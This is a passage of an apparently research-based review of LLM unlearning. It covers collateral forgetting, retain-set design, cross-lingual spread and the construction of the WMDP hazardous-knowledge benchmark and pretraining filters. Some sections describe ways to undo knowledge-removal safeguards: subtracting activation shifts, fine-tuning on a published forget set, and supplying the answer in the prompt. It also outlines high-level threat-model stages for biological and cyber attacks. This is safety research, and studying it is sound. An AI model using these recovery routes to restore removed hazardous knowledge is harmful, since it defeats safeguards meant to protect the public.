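Unlearned models can fail on unrelated questions that contain a word from the forget set. When asked which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger", the original model correctly answered "L". After training on the older set, the models produced by five of the six methods gave a wrong answer or gibberish, because the word had appeared only in forget examples. Adding a retain question about Challenger Deep penalizes a model for failing whenever it sees the word, which narrows the target without changing the forget set.

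Retain-set scores can also be misleadingly high when an evaluation reuses the training questions. NPO raised the model's score on the older set's retain questions from 27.7% to 76.5% because the training included the answers, but the score on new questions from the same tiers fell from 36.0% to 20.8%.

Methods did less damage when they trained the model to reproduce its original predictions on retain questions instead of the correct answers. JensUn++, the paper's own method, works this way. It also trains the model to refuse even after beginning to give the forbidden answer, and pairs each forget question with a retain question of the same type. When the researchers unlearned four topics in turn from Llama-3.2-3B, JensUn++ left 3% of the facts in the worst case, compared with 14% for JensUn and 29% for NPO. The model's accuracy on retain questions fell from 53.2% to 51.6%, with a larger drop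 in the nearest tier, from 44.0% to 38.7%.

The choice of retain data doesn't always matter this much. When *From Anchors to Supervision* replaced retain text about a person's neighbours with generic Wikipedia text, the score on neighbouring knowledge fell only from 0.584 to 0.564 with one update method and from 0.616 to 0.603 with another.

### Why similar sentences suffer

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) reports that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. A model can become less likely to say "Paris" after "The capital of France is" by losing the link between France and Paris, but also by losing the meaning of "capital" or by no longer expecting an answer after "is".

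The 84% is a cosine similarity between two updates to the model's weights. For one token and one weight matrix, the update is the product of the activation a that enters the matrix and the gradient g that training sends back to it. The similarity of two such updates is therefore

$$\cos(\Delta W_1,\Delta W_2)=\cos(a_1,a_2)\,\cos(g_1,g_2)$$

If the activations for France and Spain have a similarity of 0.95 and the gradients 0.88, the updates have a similarity of 0.84. Sondej and Yang found that the activations in particular were very similar across different facts, since most of what they encode is common to any sentence of this kind. The 0.84 measures how similar the directions of the two updates are, not how many capitals a model would forget after a full run.

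CIR removes the most common directions from the activations and gradients before computing each update. In an earlier test, the goal was to unlearn that Paris is the capital of France. A single similar fact, "The capital of Italy is Rome", was used to find the rows and columns of the update that would affect other capitals. Blocking these cut the harm to the Madrid fact from 33% to 5% of the effect on a paraphrase of the Paris fact.

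In *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Chang and Lee (2025) looked for the same effect in models' answers. For the forget question "When was J. K. Rowling born?", they compared three kinds of neighbouring question: those about another writer, such as Mark Twain; those about someone connected with Rowling, such as Emma Watson; and those that kept the form but changed the person, such as "When was Nelson Mandela born?" Performance fell most on questions of the same form, and fell further when the questions also shared a profession or a connection with the target. Same-form questions also made the best retain set, because they protected other questions of that form and did at least as well as the other retain sets elsewhere.

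To measure similarity of form, Chang and Lee replaced the names in two questions with placeholders, giving s₁′ and s₂′, and counted the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one into the other:

$$\text{similarity}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{\text{edits}(s_1',s_2')}{\max(|s_1'|,|s_2'|)}$$

The Rowling and Mandela questions score 1. "When was [NAME] born?" and "Where was [NAME] born?" differ by two edits in 22 characters, so they score 0.91.

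The Mandela question also asks for the same kind of fact as the Rowling question, so the model may be losing birth dates in general. Chang and Lee report that paraphrasing tests and gradient analysis support their explanation. SUITE separates the two possibilities better, because Usain Bolt's sprint time has nothing to do with a shuttle accident. After NPO training on the older set, scores fell from 36% to 26% on questions of the same form and from 44% to 16% on the nearest tier. With JensUn, scores on same-form questions fell from 36% to 24%, while scores on new questions from tiers 1 to 5 didn't fall. Similar form therefore causes some forgetting by itself, but closeness in subject can cause more.

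Training on sentences with the same form as the forgotten ones can also bring the forgotten content back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested this with invented facts, such as a person named Veyra working for a company called Lunaris Prism from 2019. Training on a sentence about another person at another company restored forgotten facts more consistently than training on a sentence about Veyra's home. The paper attributes this to overlap in representations and gradients, which fits the Paris example. If two sentences share most of an update, unlearning one also harms the other, and training on either helps to restore both.

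### Auditing a forget set before unlearning

If damage depends on how the forget set relates to other text, a company might be able to estimate it before unlearning. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject clusters and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each cluster. They unlearned each set separately, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL on two models with seven or eight billion parameters. They measured how much the model's perplexity (how badly it predicts a text) rose on the forget set, on other passages from the same cluster, and on the other nine clusters.

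With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on other passages about the same subject and 2.4 times on passages about other subjects. The order was the same for every model and method, although NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity on the forget set by no more than 65%. Su and colleagues also tested Llama with multiple-choice questions after gradient ascent, and accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same subject and 2.9 on other subjects. Unlearning therefore still damaged performance on other subjects, though less than on the same subject. The passages all come from an encyclopaedia, so their shared style may account for some of the damage on other subjects.

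To compare forget sets, they divide the damage on an evaluation set e by the forgetting achieved on the forget set f:

$$\rho_{f,e}=\frac{\log\big(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\big)}{\log\big(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\big)}$$

A value of 0 means no damage on the evaluation set, and 1 means as much damage as on the target. The averages above give about 0.81 for the same subject and 0.54 for other subjects.

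Su and colleagues trained simple regression models to predict ρ from 80 features of the texts, such as their length, their variety and the distance between the two sets' average embeddings. That distance was the strongest predictor, and damage fell as it grew. The best regression for each model and method explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in damage on a subject absent from the auditor's training data.

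The audit looks useful for ranking candidate forget sets, but its reliability is hard to judge. For UNDIAL on Llama, the paper reports a rank correlation between predicted and actual damage of at least 0.86 in one place and 0.59 in another. The auditor also had to be trained on results from 90 completed forget sets. A company that handles many requests could reuse its past runs for this, but for Ruth's request alone, running the unlearning and measuring the damage would take less work.

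### Using a forgotten fact that the prompt supplies

A model should still be able to read Ruth's employer from a CV in the prompt, because the answer reveals nothing that the prompt doesn't already contain. As the first section described, unlearning often destroys this ability, and Peng and colleagues restore it with a third term in the objective. For a question q with a supporting passage c, the term penalises the difference between the predictions of the unlearned model p_θ and the original model p₀:

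$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{context}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,c)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid q,c)\big)$$

The table shows a language model judge's scores, from 0 to 1. The first number in each cell is the score for answers from memory, which should be low, and the second is the score for answers given with the fact in the prompt, which should be high.

| Method | Gemma-2B-IT | With context term | Qwen3-8B | With context term |
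|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.19 / 0.81 | 0.25 / 0.98 | 0.14 / 0.84 | 0.20 / 0.95 |
| RMU | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.00 / 0.05 | 0.01 / 0.97 |
| UNDIAL | 0.39 / 0.82 | 0.38 / 0.98 | 0.38 / 0.97 | 0.39 / 0.98 |

Models trained with RMU forgot the facts most completely and almost lost the ability to read them, but the context term restored that ability with very little downside. With NPO, recall from memory rose by six points on both models. Models trained with UNDIAL kept more of the ability to begin with, perhaps because UNDIAL trains them towards new predictions instead of only penalising the old ones, but they also forgot less.

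The context term serves as a retain set. Its examples contain the same facts as the forget set, and they distinguish recalling a fact from reading it. Peng and colleagues limit their case to harmless but protected content, such as book chapters and a user's own records. Even for such content, the term has a drawback when a stranger supplies the passage. Someone with a leaked document about Ruth could have the model summarise it, although the leak would already have exposed her.

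### Forgetting in other languages

Translating a question changes almost all of its words but keeps its meaning. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about TOFU's fictitious authors in one language, then trained it to refuse questions about two of them in the same language or another. The table shows the model's score out of 100 on questions in the language it was taught in, and how far that score fell.

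| Taught in | Before | Unlearned in the same language | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | – | −7 |
| German | 90 | −86 | −41 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −95 | −55 | −17 |
| Russian | 95 | −90 | −10 | −6 |
| Chinese | 82 | −77 | 0 | – |

Unlearning in English spread furthest to German and Turkish, which are also written in the Latin alphabet. The Turkish result is odd because the model taught in Turkish scored only 11 on the same questions in English before unlearning. Xiang and colleagues found that such a model could often answer an English question if they told it to reply in Turkish, so it had apparently understood the question and failed only to express the answer in English.

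The forgetting was also shallow. Xiang and colleagues computed the average change that unlearning other authors made to the model's activations on English questions, then subtracted it from the unlearned model's activations as it ran. This recovered more than half of the lost English score on Qwen and about 90% on a Gemma model, along with some of the forgotten facts in the other four languages.

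Other studies disagree about how far forgetting spreads. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) trained another model on TOFU's fictional authors in ten languages and found that forgetting mostly stayed in the language of unlearning. After unlearning in English, the model made up a prize for one author when asked in English but correctly named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French. Unlearning in French damaged the answers in both languages. Languages with similar grammar shared more of the forgetting, but the correlation was at most 0.40, so grammatical similarity accounted for at most about 16% of the variation. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also reports uneven transfer on three further models and finds that it can weaken sharply between scripts.

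Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found that forgetting spread much more widely. They taught Llama-3.1-8B facts about events after its release, again in ten languages, then made it unlearn them in one language at a time. They matched each forget question with a retain question, for example pairing one about Hurricane Helene with one about Hurricane Milton. The table gives word-overlap scores averaged over all ten languages.

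| Model | Target, same language | Target, other languages | Retained, same language | Retained, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| Retrained reference | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.074 | 0.144 | 0.231 | 0.214 |
| NPO | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.739 | 0.391 |
| SimNPO | 0.147 | 0.164 | 0.779 | 0.433 |

On average, unlearning in one language made the model forget too much in the others as well, since its scores on the targets in those languages fell below the retrained reference. Shao and colleagues call the forgetting incomplete because those scores were still higher than in the language of unlearning. The results varied widely between pairs of languages. With gradient ascent and a retain loss, unlearning in Bengali left the score on English questions at 0.519, while unlearning in English left the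 score on Bengali questions at 0.009.

NPO preserved the retained facts almost completely in the language of the retain set, but their score nearly halved in the other nine languages. Forgetting spread to those languages with little of the retain set's protection. Some of this loss is general damage, since accuracy on a multilingual reading test also fell from 81% to 57%. Farashah and colleagues unlearned only two authors, which probably did less general damage and may explain why the forgetting in their study stayed closer to one language.

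Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested new wordings within a language. New wordings changed scores on forgotten facts by less than four percentage points, so they rarely brought the facts back. On retained facts, scores differed by up to 20.7 points between the trained wording and new ones, although some of that gap may have existed before unlearning.

SUITE reports a more hopeful result for pretrained facts. Besides the usual tests, it tried French and Spanish questions, role-play and other tricks that weren't in the training data. Together these revealed at most two percentage points more facts than the ordinary questions, and no additional facts for JensUn++ on Llama-3.2-3B.

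### Too narrow in meaning and too broad in form

These findings seem to conflict, since the same method can leave a fact within reach of a reverse question and also damage facts that have nothing to do with it. Both results are possible because an update spreads to whatever uses similar activations and gradients, which need not have a similar meaning. For Ruth, training only on "Where does Ruth work?" might have these effects:

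| Later question | Wanted result | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Ruth's employer? | Forgotten | Often forgotten, because the answer is the same |
| Which nurse works at St Anne's? | Forgotten | Often still known |
| The first question in another language | Forgotten | Depends on the two languages and the strength of training |
| Where does Paul work? | Kept | At risk, because only the name differs |
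| What does this CV say about Ruth's job? | Kept | At risk unless training includes such prompts |

The answer to the reverse question is Ruth's name, not the hospital's. The question about Paul has almost the same wording and the same kind of answer. Forgetting can also be too narrow if it doesn't extend to facts that people can derive from other facts, or to facts about Ruth that the forget set omits.

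Changing the data can reduce both problems, whereas longer or stronger unlearning would reduce one and worsen the other. With gradient ascent and a retain loss, moving from the older set to SUITE cut the share of facts revealed in the worst case from 16% to 4% and nearly doubled the retained score. For Ruth, the equivalent would be a forget set that includes reverse questions and a retain set that covers where other people work, what else happens at St Anne's and what Ruth has won. If the model serves users in ten languages, Shao and colleagues' results suggest that the retain set should cover all ten, even if the forget set needs only one or two.

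## Turning hazardous knowledge into something a model can be trained against

A developer who wants a model to forget knowledge useful for biological weapons can't publish an accurate list of that knowledge, because the list would help people who want to build them. *The WMDP Benchmark* substitutes material that is safe to publish. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the benchmark consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that cost more than $200,000 to develop.

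Academics and technical consultants began with threat models of the stages an attacker would go through. They chose categories of knowledge that would help at those stages, wrote questions about them, and collected texts on the same subjects to serve as forget sets. A developer who trains against those texts hopes to remove the knowledge the threat models describe, but each of these steps can leave out some of that knowledge or include knowledge that doesn't belong with it.

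| | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Planning, designing, building, testing and releasing a pathogen | Scouting a target, finding flaws, breaking in and keeping access | Obtaining, making, purifying, moving and using a substance |
| Questions | 1,273 | 1,987 | 408 |
| Forget set | Research papers behind the questions | Passages from GitHub, found by keyword | None |

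### From threat models to questions

The biology questions fall into six categories: dual-use virology (knowledge that can serve both good and harmful purposes), bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics, enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, viral vectors, and "expanding access", which concerns how people might obtain pathogens. The questions don't cover the threat model evenly. The researchers added no separate material on releasing a pathogen because they considered it too sensitive, so the benchmark covers little of a stage where knowledge could do great harm. In cybersecurity, about 1,240 of the 1,987 questions concern finding flaws and building tools to exploit them, and only 20 concern scouting a target. The researchers chose this emphasis because finding and exploiting a flaw is often the hardest part of an attack.

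The researchers sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest level includes general biology and computer security, which a model should keep. The questions test the middle level, such as expert virology, because it is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the most dangerous knowledge. The highest level includes instructions for making a particular weapon, and the benchmark leaves it out. The researchers also favoured offensive knowledge over defensive knowledge such as biosafety procedures, which a model should be able to explain.

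Experts flagged WMDP questions they thought too sensitive, and the team removed them. For biology and chemistry, two more experts checked every question, and lawyers reviewed the whole set against US export controls. A low WMDP score therefore means that a model does badly on material that experts and lawyers judged safe to publish. The researchers think such a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They don't claim that a model with a high score could help one, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

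### How the forget sets were built

For biology, the forget set contains papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, that the researchers had used to write the questions. The retain set contains papers from across general biology, excluding those in the forget set and any that match keywords for the hazardous topics. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports 24,453 papers in the forget set and 66,360 in the retain set. It also notes that the WMDP release doesn't include the keyword list or the source paper for each question, so outsiders can't check exactly how the two sets were separated.

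The keyword rule probably leaves some papers near that boundary out of both sets. A paper on vaccine trials that contains an excluded word can't enter the retain set, and it enters the forget set only if somebody wrote a question from it. Results on the Challenger disaster suggest that retain examples close to the target matter a lot, and this rule removes many of them.

The researchers collected the cybersecurity texts by searching GitHub for phrases such as "firmware extraction", "network sniffing" and "evading detection". A language model, Mixtral-8x7B, then rated each passage from 0 to 10, and they kept those that scored 9 or more. They instructed the model to look for passages detailed enough to let a reader carry out an offensive operation, and to reject textbooks and code that discuss attacks in less detail. For the retain set, they searched for terms such as "databases", "operating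 systems" and "web development".

"Hazardous" therefore means different things in the two forget sets. A biology paper qualifies because an expert drew a question from it, whether or not it explains how to do anything, while a cybersecurity passage qualifies because a language model classified it as usable instructions.

The researchers didn't attempt unlearning for chemistry because they were less sure that the reduction in hazard would outweigh the loss of general ability. One reason may be that the largest category of questions, 127 of the 408, covers basic scientific knowledge of the materials and their properties, much of which any chemist needs.

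They also did not use their subject-specific retain sets when they tested RMU. They used WikiText instead, because RMU worked better when the retain text was very different from the forget text. Similar text could reteach the model what it was supposed to forget. They unlearned biology and cybersecurity together. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after unlearning. The first four columns are MMLU subjects that the model should still know, and the last column is the WMDP chemistry questions, which they did not try to unlearn.

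| Model | Virology | College biology | Computer security | College computer science | Chemistry (WMDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 52.4 → 25.9 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 65.0 → 45.0 | 50.0 → 49.0 | 45.8 → 45.8 |
| Yi-34B | 57.2 → 22.3 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 58.6 → 55.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 50.0 → 34.3 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 | 55.2 → 54.7 |

After RMU, accuracy on introductory virology questions fell to about the level of guessing on two of the three models, as low as on the hazardous questions. Chemistry scores hardly changed, so the models hadn't lost the general ability to answer multiple-choice questions. RMU damaged knowledge of virology broadly, including the introductory material that experts had separated from the hazardous material.

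### The 122 withheld questions

While writing the biology questions, the researchers withheld 122 that they considered too sensitive to publish. They later used these to test whether the public questions are a good proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. Zephyr-7B's accuracy was similar on the private and public questions, both before and after RMU, and *The WMDP Benchmark* concludes that the public questions are a reasonable proxy.

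The result shows only that the more sensitive questions of this kind respond to unlearning much as the less sensitive ones do, because the private questions were written by the same experts, using the same threat model and format. The test can't detect hazards that nobody wrote a question about. It also covers only one model and one update method, and there is no equivalent test for cybersecurity. With 122 questions, an accuracy of around 30% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

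Using RMU weakens the test further. A model that produces gibberish on biology, like those of Pal and colleagues, would fail both sets of questions, even if the public set poorly represented the knowledge in the private one. A method that removed individual facts without disrupting the whole subject would make a better test.

### What a multiple-choice score measures

Models can also answer some WMDP biology questions correctly without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They removed the questions that three language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model scores each answer separately and can't compare the options.

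They then used both versions on models with 6.9 billion parameters that they had trained from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. The filtered models are useful for unlearning research because they approximate a retrained reference, which WMDP otherwise lacks. Training had a long main phase and a shorter final phase with more scientific text, and the "lighter" filter was less strict only in the final phase. The table gives percentage accuracy.

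| Training data | Multiple choice, 868 questions | Answers scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Lighter filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when each answer was scored separately, but scored about 35% when they were shown the options together, even though the easiest questions to guess had been removed. Some knowledge may have survived the filter and helped only when the models could compare answers, but general test-taking cues are a likelier explanation. Unlearning studies often treat a score of 25% as the sign of complete forgetting. These results suggest that a model never trained on the subject would score above 25% on the multiple-choice version, so a score that low can be a sign of damage to the model.

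In the same study, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology forget set with false information, then trained filtered models on the result. They expected the models to become more ignorant, but the scores often rose. False documents shouldn't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that biological-sounding text made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions. If so, scores can rise without any gain in true knowledge, and presumably an update that disrupts the use of those cues can lower scores without removing knowledge.

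### How well the questions match the corpora

Unlearning a set of documents should make a model forget the answers those documents contain. An appendix to *SHRED* tests how many WMDP answers the forget sets could contain. The researchers took the words of at least seven letters from each correct answer, left out very common ones, and searched the matching forget set for the rest. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology answers but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers.

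Even 46.1% overstates the match, because a document that shares one word with an answer rarely covers the same knowledge. The researchers inspected the first five matching cybersecurity questions. In one, the word "special" in an answer about passwords had matched "specially" in a document about graphics memory. In another, "address" meant a location in a program's memory in the answer and a network identifier in the document. Only one of the five documents would help with its question, and only by analogy, because it showed how to use a similar feature of the same tool.

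From this, *SHRED* estimates that the forget set teaches the answers to 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. But a fifth of 46.1% is about 9%, and five questions are too few for a precise figure. If the five were a random sample, the true share of genuine matches could be from under 1% to about 70%, which would put the estimate between almost zero and a third of the benchmark. The method can also miss real matches, because an answer made up of short words or numbers can't match, and a document can teach a fact without using the answer's wording.

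Nobody inspected the matches for biology. Accidental matches are more likely there because the forget set is much larger, with 24,453 papers against 1,000 cybersecurity documents. But real overlap must be higher too, because the experts wrote the questions from those same papers. A model could therefore do badly on the biology questions because it had forgotten those particular papers, while keeping hazardous knowledge from other papers.

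The cybersecurity mismatch affects how to read unlearning results. On Zephyr-7B, *SHRED*'s method, which suppresses particular tokens in the forget texts, lowered accuracy by only three to five percentage points, while RMU lowered it from 44.0% to 28.2%. *SHRED* attributes the difference to RMU disrupting reasoning about the whole domain, including questions that the documents never covered. The researchers have a motive to favour this explanation, since it excuses their method's weak result, but it fits Pal and colleagues' results from training on keywords alone.

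WMDP sought methods that generalise from a sample, so it never claimed that the documents contained the answers. But the fewer answers the sample contains, the harder it is to tell that generalisation from broad damage to the model.

Many of the cybersecurity questions test skill rather than recall. About 880 of the 1,987 belong to categories that involve reading low-level code, interpreting functions or dissecting network traffic. One of the five questions the researchers inspected asks for the output of a short program. The answer isn't in any document, so a model has to work it out with the same skill it would use to debug ordinary software. Unlearning can lower the score on such a question mainly by damaging that skill.

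### Knowledge that also serves medicine and defence

The boundary would be hard to draw even with a perfect test, because the same facts often have both harmful and beneficial uses. Gene therapy, for example, depends on viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. *The WMDP Benchmark* acknowledges the medical benefits but includes the topic among the hazards, arguing that wide public access to the details would be of little value and could do harm. A patient reading about a treatment, or a biology student, might disagree. In cybersecurity, the researchers accept that unlearning may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

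The proposed remedy is to run two models, an unlearned one for ordinary users and the original for approved users such as virologists and security professionals. Part of the boundary problem then becomes deciding which people to trust rather than which facts to remove, since the developer has to verify who its customers are and what they intend. Over-forgetting would also do less harm to experts who pass the check, but not to those who never apply or whom the developer turns down.

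A further difficulty is that harm may come only from a combination of facts. Write h(S) for the harm that someone could do with a set of facts S. The forget loss is an average over separate examples, which suits a target where each fact is harmful by itself. A dangerous plan may look more like this:

$$h(\{a\})\approx h(\{b\})\approx h(\{c\})\approx 0,\qquad h(\{a,b,c\})\gg 0$$

No single document's content is then enough to justify putting it in the forget set. As with deep unlearning, removing one of the three facts would be enough, and the sensible choice would be the one with the fewest good uses. *The WMDP Benchmark* took a version of this approach in cybersecurity by asking about components that are mainly offensive. But removing a fact offers little protection if an attacker can look it up elsewhere, and the paper says that some of its biology categories consist mainly of knowledge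 that a low-skilled person can find through routine online sources.

The remaining obstacle for an attacker may be practical skill, which text conveys poorly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is some evidence against the first link in WMDP's chain, from written knowledge to ability. If models that still had their knowledge gave these novices little help in the laboratory, removing it would not have hindered them much.

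The trial doesn't show that written knowledge is harmless. It tested novices, and a trained biologist who lacks one piece of information might gain much more from a model. It used models from mid-2025, and later ones are considerably more capable. It could also have missed a real effect, since a trial with 153 people split evenly into two groups would miss a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% more than half the time. Finally, it didn't compare a model with an unlearned version of itself, the comparison a developer would need.

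The WMDP paper addresses the objection that equipment and materials are the real bottleneck. It argues that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken that bottleneck, that some knowledge helps people get around it, and that knowing about a more dangerous agent raises the expected harm even if most attempts fail. It also states that the benchmark's questions cover some practical know-how, such as troubleshooting experiments. These are reasonable arguments for measuring knowledge, but they don't show how much risk a drop of 30 percentage points on the benchmark removes.

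### Drawing the line in pretraining data

Developers who filter hazardous text out of training data have to draw the same boundary and apply it to hundreds of millions of documents. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model read 15,231 papers from WMDP's biology forget set and list scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. They kept 6,178 terms after a second check of each one and a rule that at least 40% of its occurrences had to be in hazardous papers. Their filter flags any document that contains two or more of these terms. The strong version deletes every flagged document, and the lighter version uses a small classifier to decide which ones to delete.

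The list extends far into medicine. A random sample of its terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "immunosuppressive therapies", "memory b cells" and "bioinformatics". The 40% rule allows this because a term can be on the list even if most of its uses are in general biology.

The list's recall is the share of target documents it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that belong to the target. On papers from the WMDP collections and rewritten versions of them, recall was 98.0% and precision 58.3%. When the test also included web documents, recall was 98.2% and precision 44.0%.

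Both precision figures are probably too high for the web as a whole, because more than a third of the test documents belonged to the target. To train their classifier, the researchers had a language model judge about 75,000 web documents that the keyword list had flagged. It placed only about 11% in the target, which is a more realistic estimate of precision. If those documents were typical, nearly nine in ten of the web documents the strong filter deleted were harmless by the filter's own definition. The strong filter removed 8.4% of the main training data, or about 35 million documents.

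The recall figure is also limited because the test used only web documents that the keyword list had already flagged. A page that discussed the target without technical terms could therefore never count as a miss.

The amount deleted also depends heavily on the classifier's threshold. In the final phase of training, the keyword list alone removed 9.4% of documents. Adding the classifier with a very cautious threshold of about 0.01 reduced that to 5.0%, and a threshold of 0.5 reduced it to 2.0%. All three filters use the same definition of the hazard but differ in how sure the developer wants to be that a document is safe before keeping it.

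Despite all these false positives, filtering did little measurable harm. The strong filter lowered the average of four general tests from 56.1% to 55.5%, and the lighter one raised it slightly. The same labels could do much more harm in a forget set. If a filter wrongly removes a paper about vaccines, the model can still learn about vaccines from other documents, but if the paper is in a forget set, the model is trained against it. Missing a hazardous document is worse for a filter, because the model then learns from it directly. Leaving one out of a forget set may not matter much, because forgetting in a broad domain tends to spread. A filter should therefore favour recall and a forget set should favour precision, so one set of labels probably won't suit both.

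The approach also relies on WMDP's judgment of which knowledge is hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues say they didn't try to settle what counts as acceptable and used the WMDP biology questions as their target. Their keywords came from WMDP's papers, their classifier learned from WMDP's labels, and their main test was WMDP's questions. Good results at every stage therefore show that the stages agree with one another, but add no evidence that the original experts chose the right topics.

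The large AI companies' practices are even harder to assess. By August 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were among the developers that had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none of them gave precise details of what they had removed, how much they had removed, or how they had checked the result.

### Hazard tiers for biological data and AI systems

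A yes-or-no label treats a textbook chapter and a detailed protocol the same if both fall on the same side of the line. Several proposals from 2026 use graded tiers instead. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for pathogen data. They assign specific types of data to each level by how much they expect the data to contribute to dangerous abilities in a model trained on them. They are concerned with models that learn from biological sequences, structures and images as well as text. They report that more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting.

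This definition suits unlearning better than a list of topics because it is based on what a model gains from the data. Two papers on the same virus could be at different levels if only one contained measurements from which a model could learn to predict dangerous properties. But the levels still rest on expert expectations. Testing them directly would require training models with and without each type of data, as O'Brien and colleagues did for text.

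*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) sorts the abilities of AI systems, rather than data, into tiers based on how useful each ability is for misuse, how easily people can access it, and how serious the consequences would be. Data analysis, for example, is in the low tier. The paper describes the scheme as a heuristic for coordinating policy, not a validated scoring system. Because access affects the tier, the same ability could be more hazardous in a model that anyone can download than in one behind an identity check, a difference that a forget set cannot represent.

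*BioTIER* (2026) links levels of risk to levels of access. It tests whether models refuse requests, not what they know. It criticises most existing policies for recognising only public and private access and giving little guidance on verified researchers. It also describes the thresholds Anthropic uses for its own models. The lower one concerns help for people with basic technical backgrounds pursuing known kinds of biological weapon, and the higher one concerns experts and novel weapons.

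| Scheme | What it classifies | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| *The WMDP Benchmark*, biology | Research papers | Whether experts wrote a question from the paper |
| *The WMDP Benchmark*, cybersecurity | Passages from GitHub | A language model's rating of usable detail |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Web documents | Keywords and a classifier, both derived from WMDP's papers |
| Bloomfield and colleagues | Types of pathogen data | Expected effect on a model trained on the data |
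| *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* | Abilities of AI systems | Usefulness for misuse, access and consequences |
| Anthropic's thresholds | Whole models | Who could get help, and with what kind of weapon |

The lower rows of the table are closer to actual harm but harder to turn into training examples. A developer can sort papers by keyword in a day or two, but labels on individual documents can't show whether a model would help an expert build something new, because that depends on the expert, the rest of the model's knowledge and the tools available.

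### The case for a rough proxy and the case against it

The best argument for WMDP is that researchers can use it. Companies' own evaluations are mostly private and tend to test a few specific routes to harm. *The WMDP Benchmark* argues that this prevents outside scientists from studying how to reduce the risk. With a public set of questions and documents, different groups can compare update methods on the same target, and critics can find the benchmark's faults. Open access to the data made it possible to discover that the longest answer is right 46% of the time and that the questions and documents match only weakly. A rough boundary may also be good enough for some purposes. A company that wants a general chatbot to know little about virology could accept losing some harmless virology.

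Publishing a forget set, however, also gives anyone who wants to restore the knowledge a convenient training set. The WMDP paper reports that fine-tuning an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set restored its performance on the hazardous questions, so the paper doesn't claim that RMU protects models whose weights are public. O'Brien and colleagues used the biology forget set for the same kind of attack. Their filtered models resisted it for 10,000 training steps, or about 300 million tokens, but a filtered model could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. That ability is worth preserving in the case of Ruth's CV, but a developer may want to block it for hazardous knowledge. WMDP's questions don't test it because they supply no passages.

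A more serious objection is that researchers may optimise for the proxy rather than for removing the hazard. A method can score well by disrupting everything that looks like virology, and the damage will barely show in the usual measure of success, a low WMDP score with a stable MMLU average. On Yi-34B, the virology score fell by 35 percentage points while the MMLU average fell by two. Synthetic textbooks can replace the forget documents, but as long as researchers use the same questions to choose the best textbook, the boundary between what to forget and what to keep stays the same.

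On balance, WMDP is useful for comparing update methods but gives weak evidence about how dangerous a model is. Developers could address some of its problems by reporting scores on introductory virology and computer security separately instead of averaging them with law and history. They could also use the version of the biology test that scores answers one at a time, compare unlearned models with models trained on filtered data instead of with random guessing, and test for generalisation by leaving one hazardous category out of the forget set. None of these changes would settle whether a fact about viral vectors belongs in the forget set. Someone has to weigh its medical uses against its risks, and a small number of experts now make that judgement for everyone who uses their data.

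## Harmful behaviour as a target, compared with factual knowledge

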